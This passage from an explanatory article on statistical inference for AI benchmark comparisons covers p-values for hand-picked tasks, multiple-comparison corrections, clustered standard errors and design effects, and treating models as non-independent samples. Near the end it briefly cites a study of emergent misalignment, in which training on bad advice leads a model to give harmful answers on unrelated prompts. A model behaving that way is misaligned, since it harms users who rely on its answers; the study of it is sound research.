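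A task writer who follows one successful trick question with another like it creates the same kind of dependence. If the standard error of A's lead were 50% larger than the formula gives, the lead's z-score would fall from 2.0 to 1.3.

Hirschauer and colleagues are stricter. They argue that without a random draw there is no sampling distribution, so p-values are "essentially uninterpretable" and researchers should leave them out. They allow exceptions, which they think are rare, where departures from random sampling demonstrably don't matter or researchers can adequately correct for them. Researchers can still describe their data and argue on scientific grounds that a finding will generalize.

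Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) use the term *apparent population* for a dataset that already contains every unit of interest, leaving nothing more to sample. All the problems in one year's mathematics competition would be an example if the claim concerns only that competition.

For A and B, refusal would mean publishing the two scores, the counts of agreements and disagreements, and an account of how the evaluator chose the tasks. Berk and Freedman also recommend real replication and suggest using one study's results to forecast another's. An evaluator could predict that A will lead by about 4 points on another team's benchmark, then run that benchmark. If the prediction held, it would be better evidence of a general advantage than the p-value of 0.045, because the second team chose its own tasks.

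The case for refusal is strong against the superpopulation p-value but weak against the other two. When a language model's words are chosen partly at random, that choice is a real chance process that an evaluator can repeat. The fixed-benchmark and permutation p-values refer to that process, so they still have a meaning when the tasks are hand-picked. Hirschauer and colleagues allow for something similar in their example of 100 students who happen to be in a classroom. A researcher may imagine a random process behind the students' answers, but any statistical inference then concerns only those students.

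### The defense of model-based inference

Sterba (2009) examines whether researchers can draw statistical inferences from nonrandom samples and, if so, about what population, a question psychologists often ask about their own studies. One answer goes back to Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern significance testing. He accepted that random sampling would not always be feasible in fields such as sociology and economics, and used a statistical model in its place. The researcher specifies a model of how the scores vary, checks it against the data where possible, and draws conclusions that hold if the model is right.

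On this view, the p-value of 0.045 means that a gap this large would be unusual for equally good models if the differences between A and B on the 500 tasks behave like independent draws from one distribution. Berk and Freedman would accept the arithmetic, but they object that researchers seldom give a reason to believe this condition and that readers tend to forget it.

Western and Jackman (1994) accept part of the objection in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, arguing that inference based on repeated sampling does not suit data that already include every available observation. They propose Bayesian methods instead, which express uncertainty about a quantity directly as a probability.

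Hirschauer and colleagues also report a more practical defense from survey researchers who recruit volunteers online. These researchers say that their methods work well enough in many settings, and that nominally random surveys rarely meet the textbook conditions either. Response rates are often 20% or much lower, so even a random list of people can produce unrepresentative answers. The second argument has less force for AI tasks because there is no nonresponse. An evaluator with a complete list of tasks can draw 500 at random and use every one of them.

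The superpopulation p-value remains useful as a minimum test. If A's lead could easily be luck even if the tasks were random draws, an unknown selection process usually gives no reason for more confidence. One exception is a benchmark deliberately balanced across topics, because its average score can vary less than that of a simple random draw, making the usual standard error too large. Even with a small p-value, selection bias could still explain the lead.

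### Comparing many models at once

Leaderboards compare more than two models, which makes false positives more likely however the evaluator interprets the test. Six models form 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 0.05 level would produce 0.75 false positives on average. The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests.

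In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) measured this rate in 2,000 simulations. Each simulation gave four equally good models the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs of models.

| Procedure | Family-wise error rate |
|---|---|
| Six uncorrected tests | 0.192 |
| Six tests with the Bonferroni correction | 0.042 |
| One overall test (repeated-measures analysis of variance) | 0.052 |

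Six independent tests would produce at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95⁶, or 0.265. The simulated rate is lower because the tests share models. If one model happens to do badly, it looks worse than all three others, so false positives tend to occur in the same simulated evaluation.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is a little less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. The overall test checks for any difference among the models, without identifying which ones differ. If A and B were two of six models, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0033, and A's 4-point lead would fall short of the about 5.8 points needed.

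Mandujano Reyes also compared six older open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,497 questions from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 paired tests were significant before correction and three after. He then fitted a mixed model, which allows for correlation between questions in the same subject, and one of the three remaining differences just missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

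His first mixed model had a random effect for each subject but none for each question. This discarded nearly all the benefit of pairing and raised the standard error of a difference from 1.3 points to about 1.6. Analysts who use mixed models for comparisons need to check that the model accounts for which results come from the same question.

Unlike most benchmark comparisons, this one used a random sample. Mandujano Reyes drew the 1,497 questions at random within each subject from all 12,032 in MMLU-Pro, so his p-values have a defined population. But that population is still a hand-built benchmark, and the models' answers to all 12,032 questions were already public. Anyone can therefore find out which model did better on MMLU-Pro in those runs by counting correct answers.

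Chandrahas tested a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, the 14,042-question predecessor of MMLU-Pro. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8). All three had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because under Holm's method an adjusted p-value can't be lower than that of a stronger result.

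These three gaps are less doubtful than their test results suggest. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas reconstructed lists of successes and failures from the overall scores and had to use an unpaired test. He notes that a paired test could only reduce the number of nonsignificant gaps. Claude's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o has an unpaired standard error of about 0.37 points, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03. If the two models' scores were as strongly correlated across questions as A's and B's, the standard error would be about 0.28 points and the p-value about 0.004. The other two gaps would have similar p-values, and all three would pass Holm's correction. However, the published table does not make clear whether one team ran all nine models in the same way. Different test conditions could produce a 0.8-point gap, and no significance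 test could identify them as the cause.

Correcting for multiple tests requires deciding which tests belong together. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) names its main tests and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to them. This method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which is less strict than trying to avoid even one. The paper reports its remaining tests as exploratory, with uncorrected p-values, so readers know which results were corrected.

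The count of comparisons should include unpublished ones. If a lab tests 20 private variants of A against B and announces only the best, the published p-value will be too small even if the lab drew its tasks at random.

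## What changes when tasks share a source?

The p-value of 0.045 for A's lead over B depends on the 500 tasks having been chosen independently. Many benchmarks are built in ways that break this condition. A builder may fill one template with different numbers, write several questions about one passage, or take dozens of tasks from one code repository. Tasks from the same source tend to be similar in difficulty, so the tenth task from one repository adds less information than the first task from another. Statisticians call a group of tasks from the same source a *cluster*.

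### The design effect

Suppose the 500 tasks come from 50 code repositories, with 10 tasks from each. The paired differences between A's and B's scores still have a variance of 0.198. Part of that variance lies between repositories, because A's lead is larger in some than in others. The *intraclass correlation* is that part as a share of the total:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance of A's true lead across repositories, and σ_w² is the variance among tasks within a repository. ρ is also the correlation between the differences on two tasks from the same repository. If ρ is 0.2, σ_b² is about 0.04, so A's true lead has a standard deviation of about 20 points across repositories.

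With G repositories and n tasks in total, the average difference has the variance

Var(average) = σ_b²/G + σ_w²/n

The ordinary formula divides the whole variance by 500, but the between-repository part should be divided by 50 because there are only 50 repositories. The variance of the mean is then 0.040/50 + 0.158/500, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points instead of 2.0.

When all clusters have the same size m, the correct variance exceeds the ordinary one by a factor called the *design effect*:

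design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 is the variance that independent tasks would have, and each of the m − 1 other tasks from the same source adds ρ. In the example, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.7. The z-score of A's lead falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the p-value rises from 0.045 to 0.23, and the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 10.5 points. Dividing 500 by 2.8 gives an *effective sample size* of 179, the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

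Adding tasks from the same 50 repositories reduces the standard error only slightly. Twenty tasks from each would lower it from 3.3 points to 3.1, while 10 tasks from each of 100 repositories would lower it to 2.4. Even unlimited tasks from the original 50 would lower it only to 2.8, which is too large for a 4-point lead to be significant.

Economists call the design effect the Moulton factor. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for applied researchers, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) stress that even a tiny correlation within large clusters can make ordinary standard errors much too small. With a ρ of only 0.02 and 200 tasks per source, the design effect is about 5, so the ordinary standard error is less than half the size it should be.

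The value of ρ in these formulas depends on what the evaluator is averaging. A repository that is equally hard for models A and B lowers both scores but does not change the difference between them. Paired differences can therefore have a much lower ρ than either model's scores, so an evaluator should not use a ρ estimated from one for the other.

### The clustered standard error

An evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to correct a standard error after the results are in. The *clustered standard error* uses the observed scores directly. For a single model, Miller gives it as

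SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on task i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. For every pair of different tasks in the same cluster, the triple sum adds the product of their scores' differences from the average. The product is positive if the model scored above average on both tasks or below average on both, and negative if it scored above average on one and below on the other. If tasks in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If they always succeed or fail together, each cluster counts as one observation.

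For a comparison of two models, the paired difference replaces s, and the calculation adds up the differences within each repository before squaring. A's average lead is 0.04 per task, so the evaluator expects A to be 0.4 tasks ahead in a repository of 10. If the tasks were independent, A's actual lead in a repository would typically differ from 0.4 by about 1.4 tasks. With ρ at 0.2, it typically differs by about 2.4, and the clustered standard error is larger than the unclustered one in the same proportion.

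Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains translations of the same mathematics questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
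| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. DROP's is about 9.3, so its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H has little more than a third as many questions but gives the precision of about 2,900 independent ones, because it uses more passages and the answers within a passage are less alike. If all clusters within a benchmark were equal in size, the ratios would imply a ρ of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

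### Predicting the loss of precision

Before running an evaluation, an evaluator on a fixed budget would like to know how much clustering will reduce the precision of the results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether a small pilot study or other systems' earlier results can predict this reduction.

The main test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns grade-school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants from each template. Qiu took 20 variants of each of 250 templates, which were derived from 100 original questions. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every variant 64 times. Qiu then simulated 1,000 evaluations under each of four plans, drawing 100 problems from this pool for each evaluation. The plans had the same mix of difficulty levels and 16 attempts per problem, and differed only in how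 many templates the problems came from.

| Plan | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

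The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide under every plan, although the true spread more than tripled. With 10 templates, the interval missed the correct score about half the time. Qiu warns that a difference of 10 points or more between two candidate models on such a subset can be noise.

Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in success rates between variants, so a second variant of the same template added very little information. In a pilot on 15 of the original questions, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. At that value, the design effect implies that going from 100 templates to 10 multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8. On problems from the other 85 questions, the measured factor was 3.5.

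The gap arises because the plan with 100 templates uses a large part of the pool, including 30 of the 40 templates available at the hardest level. A sample that covers most of a population varies less than one from an unlimited pool, which is why the survey formula given earlier includes the factor 1 − n/N. With this correction, Qiu predicted 3.49, against a measured 3.52. Those figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions between pilot and test. Predictions from single divisions were off by between −13% and +16%.

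Qiu also used the pilot to correct the intervals. Multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the pilot's design effect raised coverage to between 0.93 and 0.98 under the three concentrated plans. For the plan with 10 templates, the standard error rose from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true 9.2. But the pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one 100-problem evaluation, so it is worth running only if the evaluator reuses ρ, for example to test many versions of a model during training.

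SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories. The pilot required no new runs, because the results of many systems on each task are public. Qiu used 129 of these submissions. Tasks from the same repository are much less alike than tasks from the same template, and the median ρ was 0.034. Estimates from 10 random submissions gave a typical ρ of 0.037 and predicted that drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories would give a standard deviation 1.27 times that of drawing 40 tasks at random. For the other 119 submissions, the median ratio was 1.25, so 40 tasks concentrated in this way give about as much precision as 26 random ones. Three earlier submissions gave almost as good a prediction as 10.

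The prediction is for a typical submission, but ρ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across submissions. The prediction also covers only the spread of the scores. Giving every eligible repository the same chance of selection, regardless of how many tasks it holds, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, and widening the interval does not correct that shift.

### Where the prediction misleads

The results so far concern pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Evaluators also report pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. For pass@16 on GSM-Symbolic, the widened intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

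Coverage is probably too low partly because the pilot contains much less information about pass@16. Sixteen attempts on a problem give a fairly precise success rate, but only one pass or fail for whether any attempt succeeded. Estimates of ρ for pass@16 therefore ranged from 0 to 0.61 between pilots. Increasing the pilot from 15 to 24 questions raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82, still too low. Qiu suspects that the simple design effect may also leave out features of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16, and recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

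MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, has no source labels, so Qiu grouped its problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. When each simulated evaluation took all the problems from 12 random groups, the formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.1, close to the measured 2.9. The correction raised coverage from 0.58 to 0.95. An evaluator could easily misread these results as evidence that the problems in each group shared some hidden source.

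Grouped tasks can produce a design effect even if they share only a subject and difficulty level. Some of Qiu's simulated evaluations drew more of the hard groups than others. When Qiu kept the mix of groups fixed, ordinary intervals had coverage of 0.99 without correction. The design effect applies whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. To measure the effect of shared sources, an evaluator has to fix the mix of subjects and difficulty levels first and then estimate ρ for the sources. On SWE-bench Verified, removing differences in task difficulty cut the median ρ from 0.034 to 0.012, so much of the apparent repository effect came from difficulty.

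### Too few clusters

On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu also tried a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole repositories with all their tasks. Like the clustered standard error, it uses the clusters in the sample to estimate how much clusters differ. This fails with few clusters, for three reasons.

The estimated spread is noisy because it depends on only G cluster totals, however many tasks there are. It is also too small on average, because the calculation compares each cluster's total with an overall average that includes that cluster. For equal clusters, this multiplies the estimated variance by (G − 1)/G on average. With a single cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero. Finally, the multiplier of 1.96 is right only when the standard error is known almost exactly.

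For clusters of equal size with normally distributed averages, one can calculate the coverage of uncorrected confidence intervals. The results are close to what Qiu measured with 40 tasks.

| Repositories in the sample | Calculated coverage | Qiu's cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The agreement is partly luck, since the real repositories differ in size and Qiu drew from a small pool of them. But the calculation explains why the interval has zero width when there is only one repository, since resampling it returns the same 40 tasks every time.

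In economics, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) warned in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that standard clustered tests can produce too many false positives when there are five to thirty clusters. Researchers now have two main remedies.

*CR2 standard errors* undo the shrinkage in each cluster. For a simple average, the analyst squares each cluster's total deviation and divides the square by 1 − w, where w is the cluster's share of all tasks. This hardly changes the figure for a repository with 2% of the tasks, but doubles it for one with half of them, because that repository pulled the average strongly towards itself. MacKinnon and colleagues note that CR2 is exactly unbiased when the observations are independent and equally variable. Analysts combine it with a multiplier larger than 1.96. For clusters of equal size, the multiplier is 2.26 with ten clusters,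 2.78 with five and 12.7 with two. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) extends CR2 to a wide range of regression models and recommends computing the correction to see whether it matters. The correction makes little difference with the 50 equal repositories in the example of A and B.

The *wild cluster bootstrap* replaces the multiplier with a simulation. To test whether A and B are equally good, the evaluator divides A's lead by its clustered standard error, which gives 1.2. The evaluator then tosses a coin for each repository and, on heads, reverses the sign of all 10 differences in it. In the resulting artificial dataset, neither model has an advantage, but results from the same repository are still correlated. The evaluator computes the same ratio for thousands of such datasets, and the p-value is the share of ratios at least as far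 from zero as 1.2. The permutation test described earlier is similar but uses a separate coin toss for each task.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a version of this bootstrap for most clustered regressions, but with only five repositories the p-value can't fall below 0.06, however large A's lead is. Five repositories allow only 32 patterns of heads and tails, and at least two of them always produce the most extreme result.

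Neither remedy can supply information that the sample lacks. If all the tasks come from one repository, the results can't show how much repositories differ, so the evaluator has to get that information elsewhere. Qiu's pilot used a ρ from earlier submissions to widen the intervals, and coverage stayed at 0.94 to 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified, even for 40 tasks from a single repository.

### Sampling decides whether to cluster

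Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to cluster depends on how the researcher sampled the units or assigned them to treatments, not on whether outcomes within a cluster are correlated. They therefore reject the rule of using clustered standard errors whenever these come out larger.

In the simplest example, a researcher estimates an average from individuals drawn at random from a whole population. The ordinary standard error is correct and the clustered one is too large, even if people in the same state resemble one another, because each person entered the sample independently. If the researcher instead draws some of the states at random and then samples people within them, the standard error needs to be clustered by state, because whole states are missing from the data.

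A simulation in an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), shows how much the choice of standard error can matter. The population had ten million units in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. The researchers repeatedly sampled 1% of the units at random and estimated that average. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, about seven times as large, and its intervals always contained the true value. The clustered standard error would have been right if the 100 clusters had been drawn at random from a much larger set and the goal had been to estimate the average effect across that set.

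No calculation on the sample can distinguish these situations, because the same data are compatible with a population of 100 clusters and with one of 1,000. Abadie and colleagues therefore conclude that the decision must be based on knowledge of how the data came about.

Their argument suggests asking which repositories a claim about A and B covers. If the population has G_all repositories and the benchmark contains a random G of them, the variance of A's lead is

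Var(average) = (1 − G/G_all) σ_b²/G + σ_w²/n

This assumes that each repository holds far more tasks than the 10 in the benchmark. The same 4-point lead then gives four different results.

| Claim covers | What a repetition would change | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These 500 tasks | Only the runs, with the run noise assumed earlier | 1.4 points | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| All tasks in these 50 repositories | The tasks from each repository | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.025 |
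| All tasks in a list of 100 repositories | Which 50 repositories, and their tasks | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| All tasks in an unlimited pool of repositories | The repositories and their tasks | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.23 |

Most benchmark builders did none of this sampling. A literal reading of Abadie and colleagues' advice would then rule out clustering, because nobody sampled clusters. But nobody sampled individual tasks either, so the ordinary standard error is no better justified. For a hand-picked benchmark, both standard errors describe how much the score would vary over imagined repetitions of the evaluation, and the evaluator has to say what changes between repetitions. If a reader wants to know how a coding model will do on a company's own software, which is a new repository, the repositories should change, so the standard error should be clustered by repository.

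A system that solves 60% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has an ordinary standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the tasks were split equally among the 12 repositories, with a ρ of 0.034, the clustered standard error would be about 3.4 points. The correct figure is higher because the repositories are far from equal in size, and only three have 40 tasks or more. An analyst would also need a small-sample correction for having only 12 clusters. Even then, the wider interval would apply only to repositories like these 12, which are all written in Python, so a company that works in Java could not rely on it.

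Economists who start from a statistical model would cluster standard errors for a different reason. They treat each repository's effect as a random draw, so they cluster even if the tasks are a simple random sample. Abadie and colleagues object that this requires researchers to make assumptions about the structure of the errors that are often hard to justify. For hand-picked tasks, the two approaches differ less than they seem to, because the sampling approach also relies on an assumption that no data can confirm, namely that the repositories were drawn from a larger population.

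When an evaluator tests a change on some tasks and not others, the standard error depends on how the tasks were assigned. Suppose someone tests a new prompt by using it on all the tasks from 25 repositories and keeping the old prompt for the other 25. One group may happen to get easier repositories, so the standard error has to be clustered by repository even if the tasks are a random sample. Choosing the prompt at random for each task would avoid this problem, and running both prompts on every task would be better still.

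### Choosing the unit of inference

The *unit of inference* is whatever the analysis counts as one independent observation. Evaluation data often have several possible units, nested inside one another. In GSM-Symbolic, attempts are grouped by variant, variants by template, and templates by original question, with two or three templates per question. Clustering at one level also accounts for correlation at every level below it, so someone who wants to generalize to new questions should cluster by original question.

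Splitting tasks by template can easily miss a source that the templates themselves share. In a first analysis, Qiu separated pilot templates from test templates within each difficulty level. No template appeared in both sets, but most of the original questions behind the pilot templates also appeared in the test data at other difficulty levels. When Qiu split the data by original question instead, the pass@1 results hardly changed, but coverage for pass@16 with 10 templates fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The leak may therefore have made the correction look better than it was.

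Groupings can also cross, as in MGSM, where each question appears in all of the benchmark's languages. Clustering by question, as Miller does, accounts for the uncertainty from drawing new questions in the same languages, but not from adding a new language. That uncertainty can be large, since on XQuAD the spread between languages was far larger than the sampling error within one. Sometimes the sources aren't labeled, and researchers try to infer them from embeddings, which are numerical representations of the tasks' text. Models from one lab or family may also form clusters, which raises the same problem in comparisons of many models.

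*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) states its unit of inference, which few evaluation papers do. The paper studies why training a model on bad advice in one narrow field can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Its unit is the unique prompt rather than the individual answer, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. Where the choice of unit changes a result, the paper reports both versions.

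Nadaf trained a model three times on bad advice and collected 2,100 answers to 83 prompts. A second model judged 27.7% of the answers misaligned, which is the paper's main measurement. Treating the answers as independent would give a 95% interval from 25.8% to 29.6%. Nadaf's interval, which doesn't assume independence, runs from 21.3% to 34.6%. It is about 3.5 times as wide, so the 2,100 answers give roughly the same precision as 170 independent ones. More than half of the answers came from eight prompts, so collecting more answers to those eight would have narrowed the interval very little.

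The eight prompts are standard in research on this effect. Nadaf reports that the team that discovered the effect found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions it had selected, but in only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions it had fixed in advance. Clustering by prompt gives a fair estimate of how much a rate would vary over prompts like those in the test, but it does not correct for how those prompts were selected.

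## Do several models or labs count as independent observations?

"A beats B" is a claim about two specific models, so testing it requires independent tasks but not independent models. If B is a *fine-tune* of A (a copy trained further on new data), the two will tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes the paired standard error smaller.

Many evaluation papers make claims that extend beyond the models or labs they studied. "Language models give in when a user objects" includes models that nobody tested, and "open labs release less safe models than closed labs" applies to developers in general. For these claims, the models or labs are the sample, and ten models from three related families may provide much less information than ten unrelated models.

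Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, points out that researchers mostly test existential claims, of the form "there is a model that can do X". A single success proves such a claim. Milička doubts that testing more models can establish a claim about all models, because developers train on similar web text and train newer models partly on the output of older ones. He would rather support general claims by reasoning about how the models work.

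### Models as a sample

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether telling language models to check their work raises their scores. The evaluator runs five models on the same 500 tasks, with and without the instruction. The models' scores change by +19, +11, +4, −3 and −6 points, an average gain of 5 points.

Every model meets every task, so statisticians call the design *crossed*. A crossed mixed model splits the gain d of model m on task t into four parts:

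d = μ + aₘ + bₜ + e

Here μ is the average gain over all models and tasks, aₘ is how far this model's gain departs from it, bₜ is the same for the task, and e is everything else, including run noise. With M models and I tasks, the average gain has the variance

Var(average) = σ²(models)/M + σ²(tasks)/I + σ²(residual)/(MI)

Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points between models, 20 between tasks and 40 for the residual. The three variance terms are then 20, 0.8 and 0.64, and the standard error is 4.6 points. Nearly all of the variance comes from the first term, which is large because there are only five models, and adding tasks would not reduce it.

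| Models | Tasks | Results | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 125 | 2,500 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 2.4 |

Leaving out the first term gives a standard error of 1.2 points and a z-score above 4. That calculation is correct for the claim that these five models gain on average over tasks like these. For a claim about language models in general, the first term must be included, and the gain is then only 1.1 standard errors from zero. With five models, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.78, so the interval runs from −8 to 18 points.

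The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973, with words instead of models. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells his example. Two researchers test the same hypothesis on 20 words each and get significant but contradictory results, because each treats the 20 words as if they were the whole language. Clark called this the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. An effect is fixed when the researcher is interested in that particular unit, such as model A, and random when the unit stands for others like it.

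Repeated runs don't increase the number of models sampled, just as they don't increase the number of tasks. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term *pseudoreplication* for analyzing repeated responses from one model as though they came from independent participants. For studies with very few independent models, it recommends describing the models tested and generalizing over items rather than models, if the items come from a defined population.

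Correlations between benchmarks also treat models as the sample, because each model is one point on the scatterplot. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of measuring persuasion across 15 models and gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. As the paper notes, 15 models are therefore enough to distinguish strong agreement from none. But an observed correlation of 0.5 could still be due to chance. The figure of 0.27 also assumes that the 15 models are independent. If they carried only as much information as ten independent models, the standard error would be 0.33.

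Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested the cultural values of 20 language models in *GYROval* and state that the models are not a random sample. At least six developers contribute two or more models each. They also warn that with only 11 to 20 models as clusters, tests with a nominal 5% false-positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

### Three models and a language gap

Benito-Santos and colleagues tested whether language models do better in English than in Spanish. They used English, Spanish and multilingual versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three older designs that classify text instead of writing it. They trained all nine models to detect sexism in tweets, on three tasks with two scoring methods, and measured how much of the possible improvement over a simple baseline each model achieved.

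| Models | How the languages differ | English lead | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three multilingual | Each model works in both | 0.032 | 0.011 | 22 | 0.011 |
| Six single-language | Three models for each language | 0.004 | 0.020 | 4 | 0.85 |

*Degrees of freedom* are roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind a standard error. The single-language analysis has four because it compares six models in two groups. The multilingual analysis has only three models but 22 degrees of freedom, because the calculation starts with the models' 36 separate scores and subtracts those used to estimate the averages.

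The difference goes back to what the mixed model allows to vary. Benito-Santos and colleagues gave each multilingual model its own overall level, a *random intercept*, but assumed that all models have the same gap between English and Spanish. To generalize the gap to other models, an analyst would let it vary as well:

score = μ + aₘ + (β + gₘ) × language + e

Here β is the average gap, and gₘ, the *random slope*, is the difference between model m's gap and that average. This equation omits the terms for task and scoring method. Without gₘ, every extra task per model shrinks the standard error of β as if it were an extra model.

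For comparison, Benito-Santos and colleagues also ran a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which provides a partial check. This older method tests the gap against its variation between models. Here it has two degrees of freedom and gives p = 0.045. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for the gap of about 0.002 to 0.061, compared with 0.008 to 0.055 from the mixed model. The gap remains statistically significant because it happened to be similar across the three models. But three models is a small sample, and DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT.

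Benito-Santos and colleagues call the gap negligible for the single-language models. That seems too strong, because its 95% interval (about −0.05 to 0.06) includes the gap they found for the multilingual models. Six models gave a larger standard error than three because the comparison was between different models, so differences in their general quality did not cancel.

### Related models and unrelated models that err together

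The formula with σ²(models)/M assumes that every model is an independent draw, but many models descend from others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses lineage records from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to trace the models' family trees. One tree contains IBM's Granite 3.1 and 146 models derived from it. Models in the same family resemble each other significantly, so a researcher who downloaded all 147 would not have 147 independent observations.

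When the weights of two models are public, an evaluator can test whether one descends from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the order of units within a neural network layer being arbitrary. Before training, every order is equally likely, and ordinary training treats all positions alike. If two models are unrelated, their units should therefore match no better in their actual order than after a random shuffle. If one model descends from the other, unit 17 in the later model still resembles unit 17 in the original. The p-value is based on how the actual match compares with the shuffled ones.

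Zhu and colleagues tried such tests on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The tests also detected the link between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments). But Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if their developers used the same training data or trained one on the other's answers.

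Closed models require a method that works from outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow one from population genetics, with a prompt in the place of a gene and the model's continuation in the place of a gene variant. They recommend 128 unfinished texts, each continued 32 times by every model, and compare only the first four characters, because models cut words into tokens differently. If P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities for each continuation, the similarity is

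S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where each sum runs over all texts and continuations. Identical probabilities give 1, and models that never produce the same continuation give 0. The distance −log(S) then goes into a standard algorithm that builds a tree. Yax and colleagues applied this to 111 open and 45 closed models, and the trees largely recovered the known families. For five models of the Mistral family with a documented history, the branching was exactly right. The distance measures resemblance, though, and two models can resemble each other without common descent.

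*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined up to 349 models on each of three datasets and found that they chose the same wrong answer much more often than independent guessing would predict. If a question has three wrong options, two models that guess among them independently at random will agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Models' errors were more alike when the models shared characteristics and when they were more accurate. All the recorded features together explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in agreement, so accounting only for developer and architecture would miss much of the dependence.

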